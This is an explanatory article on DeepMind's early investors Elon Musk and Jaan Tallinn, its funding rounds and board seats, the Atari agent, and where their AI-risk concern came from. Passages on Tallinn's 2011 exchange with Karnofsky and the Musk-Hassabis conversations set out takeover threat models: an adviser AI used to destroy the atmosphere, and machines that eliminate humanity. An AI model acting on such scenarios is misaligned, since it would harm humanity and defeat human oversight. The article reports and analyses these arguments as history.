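# DeepMind's early investors and the AI risk warnings of 2014: Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and what access to the lab explains

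## DeepMind before Google and what investors could see

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence company in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010, private investors funded its research for the next three years, and Google bought it in January 2014. Two of those investors became prominent voices on AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe for humanity, up to extinction. They were Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build the internet telephone service Skype. Musk's public warnings date from 2014, the year of the sale. He and Tallinn may have seen something in the lab that frightened them, or they may have invested in DeepMind because they already worried about AI. Musk also had a grievance, having failed to keep the company out of Google's hands.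 Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what investors could see at DeepMind and how much later the public could see it.

### A company founded to build AGI

In August 2010, before DeepMind was incorporated, Hassabis announced his aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can. He was speaking at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the far future of technology held on San Francisco Bay. The journalist Hal Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), describes the talk as something of a pretext, because Hassabis mainly wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. Hassabis told the audience that some researchers had tried to write out the rules of thought by hand and others to copy the brain's physical wiring, and that both groups were on the wrong track. He proposed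 borrowing the brain's general methods instead, such as learning by replaying experiences during sleep. His opening slide showed DeepMind's logo in public for the first time.

The legal founding followed within weeks. *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, from the British company registry Companies House, gives 23 September 2010 as the date of incorporation. The firm was then called Friars 2022 Limited. According to Companies House, it took the DeepMind name on 15 November, the day Hodson treats as the official founding.

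Many futurists expected AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, because a machine that could do AI research could also improve itself. Hodson criticizes this forecast as resting on "untested presumptions". Thiel believed it, and in 2009 he had told the same conference that his main fear was that it would take too long. Legg had written about the dangers before he co-founded DeepMind. The company's goal and the worry about it were therefore public from the start, but an outsider could not tell whether DeepMind was making progress.

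### Funding rounds and seats on the board

DeepMind had no revenue in these years and paid its researchers with investors' money. A start-up raises such money in funding rounds, which are named by letter (Series A, B, C). In each round, it creates new shares and sells them at a price negotiated with the buyers. The cash goes to the company, and existing shareholders then own a smaller fraction of it. Buyers usually get preferred shares, which entitle them to be paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or wound up.

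The first round, in February 2011, raised about £2 million, of which £1.4 million came from Thiel, by Hodson's account. DeepMind's *Unaudited Financial Statements* (2012) list 2,996,998 Series A shares, so investors can have paid little more than 66 pence a share. The second round began in December 2011 at £3.5237 a share, the price DeepMind (2012) entered in its annual return. The price had risen about fivefold in under a year, and the company still had nothing to sell. A third round ran through most of 2013. The balance sheets in DeepMind's *Abbreviated accounts* (2014) imply that the second round raised roughly £15 million and the third roughly £25 million.

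Investors had to keep buying shares to maintain the same fraction of the company. DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2011) lists Founders Fund, Thiel's investment firm, as holding 1,799,861 shares. By the time of the sale, it held 4,490,487 of 16,406,358 shares, or 27%, more than the three founders combined, according to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. If it had stopped buying after the first round, its stake would have shrunk to 11%.

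What an investor learns about a company depends more on the position that comes with the stake than on its size. British law gives an ordinary shareholder the annual accounts and a vote at general meetings, but no right to read board papers or inspect the research. Larger investors often negotiate a private contract with the company that gives them more, such as regular financial reports. Beyond that, shareholders depend on the founders' goodwill. Start-up founders who will need money again next year have good reason to show investors their best work and to talk freely about where it may lead. These demonstrations give investors some access to the research, but the founders choose what to show.

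An investor director, a board member who represents the investors, is much better placed to see what the company is doing. Directors are legally responsible for how the company is run, so they receive the board papers and the budget and can question the founders at every meeting. They also owe the company confidentiality, so a director who saw something alarming could not simply publish it. A lack of technical detail in a director's later warnings is therefore weak evidence that he saw nothing.

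DeepMind's board grew as the company raised money. Luke Nosek of Founders Fund joined in the spring of 2011, after the first funding round. Tallinn joined on 23 December 2011, five days before the second round's first share allotment recorded at Companies House. Bart Swanson joined in June 2013, in the middle of the third round. The registry does not show whom each man represented, but the timing suggests that board seats came with new investment. Tallinn had a seat although his fund ended up with only about 1% of the company, according to his comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. Musk also held shares but was never a director.

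### The Atari agent

The best documented piece of DeepMind's early work is the Atari agent, a program that learned to play video games from screen images and scores. The games were made for the Atari 2600, a console of the late 1970s and 1980s. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) explains how the program worked.

The agent's only information about the state of the game was the picture on the screen, which measured 210 by 160 pixels. Software turned each picture grey, reduced it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacked it with the previous three, because a single picture does not show which way a ball is moving. The stack was the input to a neural network, which consists of many simple numerical units arranged in layers and joined by connections of adjustable strength. For each move the joystick allowed, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, the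 network output an estimate of how much reward the agent could still collect if it made that move now and played well afterwards. Most of the time the agent made the move with the highest estimate.

At first these numbers were worthless, and nobody told the program which moves were right. It had only the changes in the score, which served as its reward. Training relied on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

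$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here *Q\*(s, a)* is the true value of making move *a* in situation *s*, *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next situation, and *γ* is a factor that makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The value of a move equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best move available next. After each step, the training procedure compared the network's estimate with the right-hand side of the equation and adjusted the network's connections to narrow the gap.

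Two other techniques made this work. The agent began by moving at random, and over its first million frames the share of random moves fell to one in ten. These moves helped it find possibilities it would otherwise have missed. It also stored its last million experiences and trained on random samples of them, so that it didn't learn only from what had just happened. Hassabis had talked about replaying experience in 2010, although Mnih and colleagues took the technique from a 1993 report on robot learning.

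DeepMind's researchers tested the agent on seven games and compared its average score with those of a program that made random moves and an expert human who had played each game for about two hours.

| Game | Random moves | Atari agent | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
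| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |

The agent beat the human in three games and came close to his score in Beam Rider. It was far behind in the other three, which Mnih and colleagues attributed to the need for strategies that extend over long stretches of time. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) overstates the 2013 result when it credits the work with human-level play in six games. The paper's abstract claims only that the agent beat earlier programs in six games. More importantly, the textbook notes that although DeepMind used the same design and training procedure for every game, a network trained on one game could not play another well.

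In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, scoring for each brick the ball knocks out. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) recounts how the agent learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind it and knocked bricks out from the back. Nobody had programmed this tactic, but the equation above suggests how it can develop. Once the ball gets behind the wall by accident, the agent scores many points quickly, and the estimated value of the situation just before rises. That raises the estimated value of the situation before that one, and so on back to the first shots at the edge of the wall. The tactic would have looked like a plan to a visitor, and it is easy to see why founders would want to show it to potential investors.

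### What was private, and until when

Mnih and colleagues released their workshop paper in December 2013. Before then, outsiders had very little information about DeepMind's work. The news agency report *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) noted that the company's website was a single page, and *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) quoted the technology site Re/code's description of the firm as "secretive". By the time the paper came out, first-round investors could have been following the work for almost three years, and second-round investors for about two. They could have followed the agent itself only for a shorter time, because DeepMind had to build it first.

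From December 2013, any specialist could read the algorithm, the layout of the network and the scores in the paper, but it does not mention the tunnel. A fuller account, covering 49 games, appeared in *Nature* in February 2015. Kumaran and Hassabis report that the agent did better than earlier learning methods in 43 of those games. In more than half of the 49, it reached over 75% of the level of a professional human games tester, on a scale where random play counts as 0% and the tester as 100%.

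Investors who saw the agent at work during 2013 were therefore ahead of publication by months on the basic result and by as much as two years on the wider range of games. That lead was shrinking by the time Musk spoke, because all six directors, including Tallinn, had resigned on 24 January 2014 and the old shareholders had sold. DeepMind's work between that day and the *Nature* article was done as part of Google, and its former investors had no more right to see it than anyone else.

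### The sale to Google

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google, according to Hodson. Facebook was also interested, and *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported the outcome as a defeat for Facebook. Musk tried to arrange a rival bid too. Before the deal, Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, inspected DeepMind's code. DeepMind had £31,986,975 in the bank at the end of 2013, and its accounts imply that it had used up about £6 million or £7 million that year. At that pace it could have carried on for several years, so lack of money did not force the founders to sell. Hodson adds that Hassabis had sketched out a plan to pay for research by designing games. Google could offer computing power and more money than another funding round was likely to raise.

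Google never published the price, and the early reports differ. Re/code reported $400 million, while City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* gave the figure in pounds. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a history of DeepMind, puts the price at about $650 million. His figure and City A.M.'s roughly agree. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* (2014) converted $500 million to £302 million, and at that rate £400 million is about $660 million. Spread evenly over all the shares, £400 million comes to about £24 a share, nearly seven times what investors had paid in the second round.

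As conditions of the sale, Google accepted the founders' ban on military use of DeepMind's technology and agreed to an ethics and safety review board. Hodson, relying on an unnamed person familiar with the transaction, describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers drew up in the year before the sale. It gave the board control of any AGI that DeepMind might build, so that Google could not take it over alone. If that is right, the founders took AI risk seriously enough to bargain over it with a buyer, and investors who talked to them in 2013 could hardly have missed their concern. Newspaper readers could learn of it soon afterwards, because Efrati reported the board's existence on 26 January 2014, two days after the directors resigned.

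The board's membership and work stayed secret for much longer. Hassabis said in January 2016 that it had met and that its discussions were confidential. Three years after the sale, DeepMind still refused to tell The Guardian who sat on it, though one of Hodson's sources later said that all three founders were members.

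## Elon Musk's investment in DeepMind and what he learned there

Hassabis had raised AI risk with at least one future shareholder well before he negotiated over it with Google. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) traces Musk's investment in DeepMind to a 2012 conversation between Musk and Hassabis. Isaacson's source was Hassabis, recalling the conversation about ten years later.

### The conversation at SpaceX

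Musk and Hassabis met at a Founders Fund conference and got on well, and Hassabis later visited the SpaceX rocket factory near Los Angeles. In the canteen, Musk explained that he wanted to send people to Mars as insurance against a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization on Earth. Hassabis told him to add artificial intelligence to the list, because machines might surpass people and decide to get rid of them. Musk said nothing for almost a minute. He told Isaacson that during such silences he pictures how events might play out over many years. He decided that Hassabis might be right, and he invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

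In this story, Musk is persuaded by an argument, and nobody shows him any software. He could have heard the argument elsewhere, since Legg had written about the dangers before he co-founded DeepMind. But Musk heard it from the head of a company that was trying to build AGI, and he may have taken it more seriously for that reason. If a founder's private opinions count as access to the lab, Musk had some access before he invested, but he learned nothing from it about DeepMind's progress.

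Hassabis was also going to have to raise a third funding round for DeepMind. Musk had already spent a fortune on protecting humanity from extinction, so telling him that he had overlooked a threat was a good way to interest him in a company working on it. Hassabis may still have been sincere, as the safety board that he and his co-founders later demanded from Google suggests.

### What the $5 million bought

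The annual return that DeepMind (2014) filed after the sale lists 505,051 shares under the Elon Musk Revocable Trust, with a transfer date of 17 March 2014. The person who sets up a revocable trust can take back its property at any time, so in practice the shares were Musk's own. They made up 3.1% of the company. By Pulse's count, Hassabis had almost seven times as many shares and Founders Fund almost nine times as many. Musk's stake was about three times as large as that of Tallinn's fund.

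The number of shares also helps to date the purchase. At $9.90 a share, $5 million buys 505,050.5 shares, which rounds up to Musk's holding of 505,051. The same return lists 5,051 shares for the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, which is what $50,000 buys at that price, again rounded up. The two matches are unlikely to be chance. They support Isaacson's figure of $5 million and suggest that Musk bought all his shares at once.

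They also suggest that he bought them in 2013. The latest share price in DeepMind's return of September 2012 was £3.5237, or about $5.50, at which $5 million would have bought roughly 900,000 shares. The Companies House index shows no new shares between 12 March 2012 and 28 March 2013, when the third funding round began. It then lists further allotments on 16 April, 14 June and 2 December. The index does not name the buyers, so Musk could have bought his shares in any of the four 2013 allotments.

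The average share price fits less neatly. Dividing the roughly £25 million that DeepMind raised in the third round by all the shares created between the 2012 return and the sale gives about £4.25 a share, while $9.90 was a little over £6 at the time. Employees may account for the difference, since start-up staff often receive options to buy shares cheaply and use them when the company is sold, which would lower the average. The third round is therefore the most likely date for Musk's purchase, although only the list of who received shares in each allotment could settle it.

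If Musk did buy in 2013, at least three months passed between the canteen conversation and the investment, and possibly more than a year. He could have learned a good deal about DeepMind in that time, from Hassabis or other investors. Isaacson's biography puts the two events too close together to allow for this.

The stake gave Musk little formal power. A DeepMind spokesperson told Pulse that the founders always held a majority on the board, so not even Founders Fund could outvote them. Musk was not a director, but his friend Luke Nosek was. Nosek had co-founded PayPal with Musk and Thiel, and he also sat on the board of SpaceX. His duty of confidentiality would not have stopped him from telling another shareholder about results the founders were happy to show. Musk probably learned more through Nosek and Hassabis than his 3% stake entitled him to know.

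### Musk's reasons, and Vicarious

Musk told CNBC in June 2014, five months after Google bought DeepMind, that he had invested in the company to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence", not to make a return. He said he saw a potential danger in AI. This interview is the best evidence of his motive because he gave it only about a year after he probably invested, when he had no AI company of his own and no lawsuit about AI. However, he had just lost DeepMind to Google, which may already have influenced his account.

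Musk still made a profit: at the price City A.M. reported for the whole company, his shares were worth about £12 million, or some $20 million, four times what he had paid. That doesn't show he was investing to make money, and the gain was small for a man already worth billions.

Three years later he put more weight on what he had learned from the investment. AI Business' *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* (2017) quotes an interview with Vanity Fair in which Musk said that the stake "gave me more visibility into the rate at which things were improving". He added that AI was advancing far faster than people realized, and that they failed to notice mostly because they did not see robots walking around in everyday life. The article also says the stake gave him ammunition for his warnings, but that is the reporter's interpretation. Musk himself spoke of the speed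 of progress and did not name any result or program that had impressed him.

Both interviews imply that Musk was worried about AI before he invested, since someone who buys into a company to watch for danger must already suspect there is some. Owning the shares could still have changed how urgent the danger looked to him, and someone who thinks a catastrophe may be ten years off has much more reason to speak out than someone who thinks it is possible one day.

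Musk's money went to DeepMind itself, so by investing to keep watch on the company, he also funded the research that worried him. His $5 million was about half of what DeepMind spent in 2013. An investor who expected the work to go ahead regardless could accept that, and DeepMind had other backers. In his explanation, Musk did not indicate what he planned to do if he saw something alarming, and when the CNBC interviewers asked what could be done about the dangers, he said he did not know.

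On 21 March 2014, four days after his DeepMind shares changed hands, The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had joined a $40 million funding round for Vicarious, a San Francisco company that wanted to reproduce in software the workings of the neocortex, the part of the brain responsible for vision, language and reasoning. He told CNBC that he made both investments for the same reason, to have a view of AI research. The timing supports him, because he had just lost the view that his DeepMind stake gave him. The Vicarious investment cannot explain how his concern began, but it shows that he was still willing to fund companies with very ambitious goals in AI a few months before he compared the danger to the film *The Terminator* on television.

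### The clip on the plane

Only one story describes Musk looking at a specific piece of DeepMind's work. Pixelstech's *A Clash of Titans Between Elon Musk and Larry Page* (2023) says that DeepMind sent its investors a video of its Atari agent playing Breakout, in which the agent learned to tunnel behind a wall of bricks. Musk and Nosek received the video while travelling on Musk's private plane with Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive. Page overheard them discussing it, which gave him the idea of buying DeepMind.

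Pixelstech retold the story about ten years later and is careless with the technical details. It claims the program surpassed all human players, but DeepMind's own paper compared it with a single expert. An earlier version appears in *Genius Makers* (2021), a history of modern AI by the New York Times reporter Cade Metz, who attributes it to Nosek and writes that Nosek told a colleague about the flight. The story therefore began with one of the three men on the plane, but it reached print second-hand and some eight years later. Nosek also had some reason to like the story, because it makes his conversation the start of a famous deal.

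The setting is believable, since Musk had once considered Page a very close friend (Thier, 2023, *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*) and their quarrel over AI had not yet ended the friendship. The part about Page is more doubtful. Isaacson writes that Musk told Page about DeepMind a few weeks after talking to Hassabis in 2012. If so, Page didn't need to overhear anything to learn about the company. The two stories could both be true if Page paid little attention the first time and the video changed his mind.

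For Musk, the date of the flight matters more than how Page found out. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google, so if the flight prompted Google's interest, it would have taken place in the first half of that year or earlier. Musk probably bought his shares in the same year, on 28 March at the earliest. If the flight came first, Nosek may have shown Musk the video while he was still deciding whether to invest, and the demonstration would then have contributed to a purchase that Isaacson attributes to an argument alone. If Musk already owned his shares, the video was part of the monitoring he had paid for. No known source gives a date precise enough to show which came first.

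Even if Musk watched the whole video, he learned a limited amount from it. A clip of Breakout shows a program that plays well and has found a clever tactic, but not how long the training took or how the same design performed on other games. An engineer might have asked about both, but it is unknown whether Musk did.

His other claims to inside knowledge are even less specific. In November 2014 he wrote, in a comment on the website Edge, that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was advancing, but he did not describe what he had seen. He wrote this only ten months after the sale, much closer to the events than Metz's book or the Vanity Fair interview. But Musk was the only witness, and he wanted readers to believe that he knew something they did not. Together, the accounts consist of a secondhand description of one video and a general claim from Musk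 himself. None shows that he visited DeepMind's offices or had access to its code.

### When Musk's concern began

In Isaacson's version, Hassabis added AI to Musk's list of threats in 2012. Maureen Dowd's 2017 Vanity Fair profile describes the same conversation differently. Musk told Hassabis that settling other planets was the most important project in the world, and Hassabis answered that his own project, superintelligence, was more important. Musk replied that this was one reason to go to Mars, since people would need a refuge if AI turned on them. Hassabis, amused, said the AI would simply follow them there. In this version, Musk brings up the danger, so he must have thought about it before.

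A third version appeared in December 2023 in a New York Times article that the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) also carried. In it, Hassabis says the Mars plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to the planet and destroy them. Musk is speechless because he had not considered that danger. This could mean either that he had never thought about dangerous AI or that he had, but assumed Mars was far enough away.

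The point about Mars is the best supported part of these accounts, because Musk repeated it long before any of them appeared. When the CNBC interviewers suggested in June 2014 that people could escape to Mars, he replied, "The A.I. will chase us there pretty quickly." Hassabis gives the same answer in both Dowd's version and the Times's. Musk had clearly taken in the argument within two years of the conversation, but we can't tell from his remark whether he had worried about AI before then.

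On 28 April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he co-founded in 2015 with Sam Altman and others. Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had had "extreme concerns about AI for a very long time". He gave no starting date in the quoted testimony, and a worry that began in the SpaceX canteen would have been about fourteen years old by then, so his words do not contradict Isaacson. He said that he had focused on the problem more intently after meetings with President Barack Obama and with Google failed to address the risks. The article does not report him mentioning a demonstration at DeepMind.

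Musk had a strong interest in giving that answer. He was asking for $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, and his case depended on having paid for a charity that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. A long-held fear of AI made that claim more convincing. The damages were to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, but Musk also owned a competitor, xAI, that stood to gain from a weaker OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer, Bill Savitt, told the jury that safety had not been a priority for Musk and that he had called employees who worked on it "jackasses". Savitt was paid to argue OpenAI's side, so neither his account nor Musk's is neutral evidence of what Musk believed in 2012.

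Hassabis had something to gain from his version too. When Isaacson's book came out, he was running Google's AI research and competing with OpenAI and others, and the canteen story presents him as someone who warned about AI before it was fashionable and alerted its best-known critic. But the story is also awkward for him, because it shows him describing his own product as a possible threat to human survival while he was looking for investors. Musk contributed an explanation of his own silence to the passage, which suggests that he accepted the scene even though it credits Hassabis with the idea. This is a reason to believe that the conversation affected Musk, though Dowd's version, published six years earlier, casts doubt on whether it was the first time he had thought about the danger.

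## Jaan Tallinn's investment, his board seat and the institutes he co-founded

Tallinn's concern about AI is easier to date than Musk's. In the spring of 2011, about half a year before he joined DeepMind's board, he spent six weeks arguing about the danger, mostly by email, with a sceptic who published the exchange with his permission. He had been reading about the subject since at least 2008.

### The essays and the meeting of March 2009

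Tallinn was still at Skype when he came across the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian charity concerned with the safety of advanced AI. Tallinn said on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast in April 2026 that this was in 2007 or 2008. Yudkowsky was writing on a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, where his posts were hard to follow because they came in no clear order and attracted long comment threads. Tallinn wrote a program that sorted the posts by date, labelled their links and cut off each thread where Yudkowsky stopped replying. He eventually concluded that Yudkowsky could write faster than he himself could read, and emailed him.

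The two men met in March 2009 at a restaurant in San Francisco airport and talked for four hours, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). Tallinn recalled he had been a sceptic until then. On Hsu's podcast he said the meeting convinced him he had to do something about AI. He gave these accounts 14 and 17 years after the meeting, but what he said in 2011 supports them.

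The argument that persuaded Tallinn was recursive self-improvement, the idea that a machine able to do AI research could keep improving itself. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed it in 1965, and Yudkowsky feared that the process might go too fast for anyone to intervene. In a conference interview published by Effective Altruism (2018), Tallinn called this the main realization and said he had got it from Yudkowsky's posts. He also said that, as a programmer, he looks for a bug in such arguments, and if he cannot find one, he assigns the conclusion some probability.

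Nobody needs to visit a laboratory to do that, and DeepMind didn't have one at the time, since its founders did not incorporate the company until 18 months after the airport meeting. Nevertheless, Kahn (2020) writes in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that the DeepMind investment was what first alarmed Tallinn.

### The argument with Holden Karnofsky

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was trying to work out whether the Singularity Institute did anything useful. He phoned Tallinn on 10 May, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) contains a paraphrased transcript, which both men edited, and the emails they exchanged until late June.

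Tallinn admitted that he knew little about the institute's research. He valued the institute because it "was the first group to bring this problem to my attention". He put the probability that an AGI disaster would kill us "in double digits". In June he added that he saw at least a 10% chance of someone building AGI within two decades, and would revise this figure as knowledge of AI and the brain improved.

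Tallinn's reasons were very general. Human intelligence had transformed the planet in about 100,000 years and wiped out many species as a side effect. He thought a machine as far above people in intelligence as people are above insects would change the world just as completely. Karnofsky compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn replied that he felt more like a patient with a terminal disease, for whom starting too early was a much smaller mistake than doing nothing.

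Karnofsky's main objection was that a powerful AI need not act. Google Maps works out a route and displays it, but it doesn't drive the car. An AI could likewise predict the consequences of every available action and report the best one, leaving the decision to its user. Karnofsky expected programmers to build this kind of AI first, because nearly all software already worked that way. It would still be dangerous if a greedy or malicious person owned it, but the institute's research on giving machines harmless goals would do little to reduce that danger.

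Tallinn answered that very little separates such an adviser from a machine that acts. In his example, a short "master" program could keep asking the adviser which data to send over the internet to remove oxygen from the atmosphere, and then send that data. He also expected developers to use an early AGI to improve its own code, since programming teams are always short of talent and the AGI would be a very good programmer.

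Tallinn finished by splitting Karnofsky's position into three conditions. The first AGI would have to be of the Google Maps type, it would have to work without side effects, and nobody could ever use it to build an AGI of another type. Each added condition makes the combination less likely, so three independent conditions with a 90% chance each have only a 73% chance of all holding. For this reason alone, he gave the combination a less than 10% chance, and probably less than 1% after considering other evidence. Karnofsky replied that this wasn't exactly his position, although it captured his main intuitions.

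The same multiplication can count against Tallinn. Karnofsky had already pointed out that the institute's work would matter only if superintelligence arrived very suddenly and by rewriting its own code, which is also a chain of conditions. Tallinn replied that a sudden arrival could take many forms, all dangerous because people would have no time to correct a mistake. The two men never settled this, but they disagreed about probabilities and how programmers would behave, and neither appealed to a result from an AI company.

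Tallinn told Karnofsky that the AI developers he had met were not necessarily aware of the safety problem. He wrote in June that those working on narrow AI, software for one kind of task, usually were not. When developers were aware of it, he could often trace their awareness to the Singularity Institute. He also quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, as telling an Oxford conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky even if it annoyed them. Contact with developers had therefore added to Tallinn's concern before he joined DeepMind's board. He was troubled by how little thought they gave to safety, and didn't claim that any of their programs had surprised him.

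Tallinn may already have been thinking of DeepMind. Amodei suggested during the call that a company such as Google or Facebook might produce insights that changed everyone's view of intelligent systems. Tallinn thought Google might be an exception, but said he "would look to neuroscientists and AGI startups". Hassabis was a neuroscientist running an AGI start-up, and Tallinn said in 2026 that he had known him since about 2011. Tallinn also told Karnofsky that he knew of between two and five safety-conscious research groups, commercial or not. If DeepMind was one of them, it was less than eight months old at the time.

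### A 1% stake and a seat on the board

Tallinn was a director of DeepMind from 23 December 2011 to 24 January 2014. Suleyman joined the board on the same day as Tallinn. Companies House recorded both appointments on 27 January 2012, along with Legg's appointment and the departure of an earlier director, David Gammon. Tallinn's appointment was thus part of a wider change to the board at the time of the second funding round. The registry does not show whom he represented, but the Future of Life Institute's biography, *Jaan Tallinn*, calls him a former investor director.

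Tallinn was not among the first investors, although Wikipedia has described him as a Series A investor. He wrote in an online comment that he did not take part in that round and that his fund, whose final stake he put at about 1%, bought its shares in Series B and Series C. The timing of his board appointment fits this account. The fund was probably Ambient Sound Investments, an Estonian firm in which he is a partner, because DeepMind's 2012 annual return gives that firm's office as his address.

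One per cent of DeepMind's shares at the sale was about 164,000 shares, which would have cost about £580,000 at the second-round price and about £1 million at the price Musk seems to have paid. The fund probably spent an amount between the two. At the $650 million sale price Mallaby gives, a 1% stake was worth about $6.5 million, or roughly £4 million, before any share preferences. Preferences matter most when a company sells for less than its investors put in, and Google paid almost ten times that amount, so they are unlikely to have changed Tallinn's share of the proceeds much. His fund made perhaps four to seven times its money.

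It is unclear why DeepMind's founders gave Tallinn a board seat, since investors normally need a much larger stake than his to get one. They may have wanted him for his experience of building Skype, or because he already took AI risk seriously.

Tallinn's board seat gave him much better access than Musk had. His term covered the two years before DeepMind's first Atari paper, as well as the founders' negotiations with Google. He was in a good position to notice anything inside DeepMind alarming enough to change an investor's mind about AI.

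### What Tallinn has said about DeepMind

In interviews between 2018 and 2026, Tallinn said very little about DeepMind's technology. He came closest on Hsu's podcast in 2026, when he looked back on his first ten years of work on AI safety. He said he had talked to philosophers about abstract ideas and taken part in "crazy-sounding startups that are actually making surprising progress". He did not name a company, but DeepMind is the most likely candidate. Two years earlier he had told Hsu that DeepMind and Anthropic were the two notable AI companies in his portfolio, and Anthropic's founders did not leave OpenAI to start it until the pandemic.

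If Tallinn did mean DeepMind, something there moved faster than he had expected. But he mentioned this to explain why the work used to be enjoyable, before it turned into meetings with politicians. He did not say that the progress had frightened him or brought forward his AGI forecast. His 2011 estimate of at least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades would be a useful baseline for measuring the effect of two years on the board, but he does not compare it with his 2014 view in any of these interviews.

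At the 2018 conference he discussed companies that aim to build AGI, again without naming DeepMind. They typically promised investors that they would do fundamental research and then turn the results into a commercial advantage, which he said "almost never works". In his view, the groups that had made the most progress in AI were in universities or in protected sections of large, rich companies. DeepMind, which had been part of Google for four years, fits the second description well. As a former DeepMind director, he would have had good grounds for this judgement about how to fund research.

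Tallinn did not describe any program, demonstration or board discussion in these interviews. His duty of confidentiality may be part of the reason, and his interviewers were more interested in the future than in what he had seen in 2012. He has therefore said much less publicly about DeepMind's technical progress than Musk has.

Tallinn has been more open about what Hassabis intended. He said on Hsu's podcast in 2026 that Hassabis had for a while planned to build a comfortable lead in AI, then stop and use up the lead making the situation safer. This could work only if no competitor was close behind. According to Tallinn, it failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI existed, because researchers and ideas moved between companies and kept them roughly level. He didn't say when he learned of the plan. If he was a director at the time, he knew that Hassabis expected AI to become dangerous enough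 to justify stopping, but the plan wouldn't have shown him how close DeepMind was to that point.

Tallinn has talked most about why he invests. "I want to displace money that doesn't care", he told Semafor in 2023. In the spring of 2024 he explained more fully to Hsu that he hoped buying shares in AI companies would give him a voice in them and displace investors who were indifferent to the danger. He said he kept his stakes small to avoid speeding the companies up.

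If investors want to buy more shares than a company is willing to sell, each share that goes to an investor worried about its research is one that an indifferent investor doesn't get. The company raises the same amount either way, so its research goes no faster. If buyers are scarce, however, the worried investor's money adds to the total and pays for more of the research he is worried about. Keeping his stake small limits this harm but also leaves him with few votes, so he has to rely on persuasion.

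DeepMind was close to an ideal case for such an investor, since Tallinn got a board seat with about 1% of the shares. We don't know whether he displaced anyone, because the demand for shares in the second and third rounds is unknown. Anthropic fits his description less well. Semafor reports that he led its $124 million first funding round, which is hard to reconcile with his statement to Hsu that he was never a major investor.

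Tallinn gave these explanations more than 11 years after he joined DeepMind's board, so he may have been describing a strategy that he worked out later. His 2011 emails to Karnofsky support part of his account. He told Karnofsky that the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, commercial or not, and that it would be better if developers who understood the danger built the first AGI. Investing in DeepMind follows naturally from those views, especially as Legg had written about the dangers. But in 2011 Tallinn placed his hopes in the developers and did not mention keeping out other investors.

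By 2023 Tallinn thought the strategy had fallen short, and he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". He was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded had refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI research. He said their leaders worried in private but avoided any public step that would address the problem. In 2026 he said he didn't think he could make a company do something it didn't want to do. He had also turned down a board seat at Anthropic because he thought it would be a conflict of interest and would interfere with his work for the Future of Life Institute.

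At DeepMind the strategy had ended long before then, when Google bought the company, a sale that a holder of 1% could not have prevented. After that, people outside the founders' circle could influence safety only through Google or the safety board.

### A taxi in Copenhagen and the Cambridge centre

In the summer of 2011, a few months before he joined DeepMind's board, Tallinn shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price. Price (2013) recalls in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Each of those diseases kills well over a tenth of people in rich countries, so the comparison is consistent with the "double digits" estimate he had given Karnofsky in May.

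Price had heard arguments about threats to human survival many times. According to Tallinn's 2018 interview, Price began to take them seriously because someone with a reputation for practical work in software believed them. Tallinn told Effective Altruism that he deliberately attached his reputation to arguments he thought were true but that people would otherwise have ignored. This worked at Cambridge, where Price's colleagues at Trinity College queued up to thank Tallinn for Skype.

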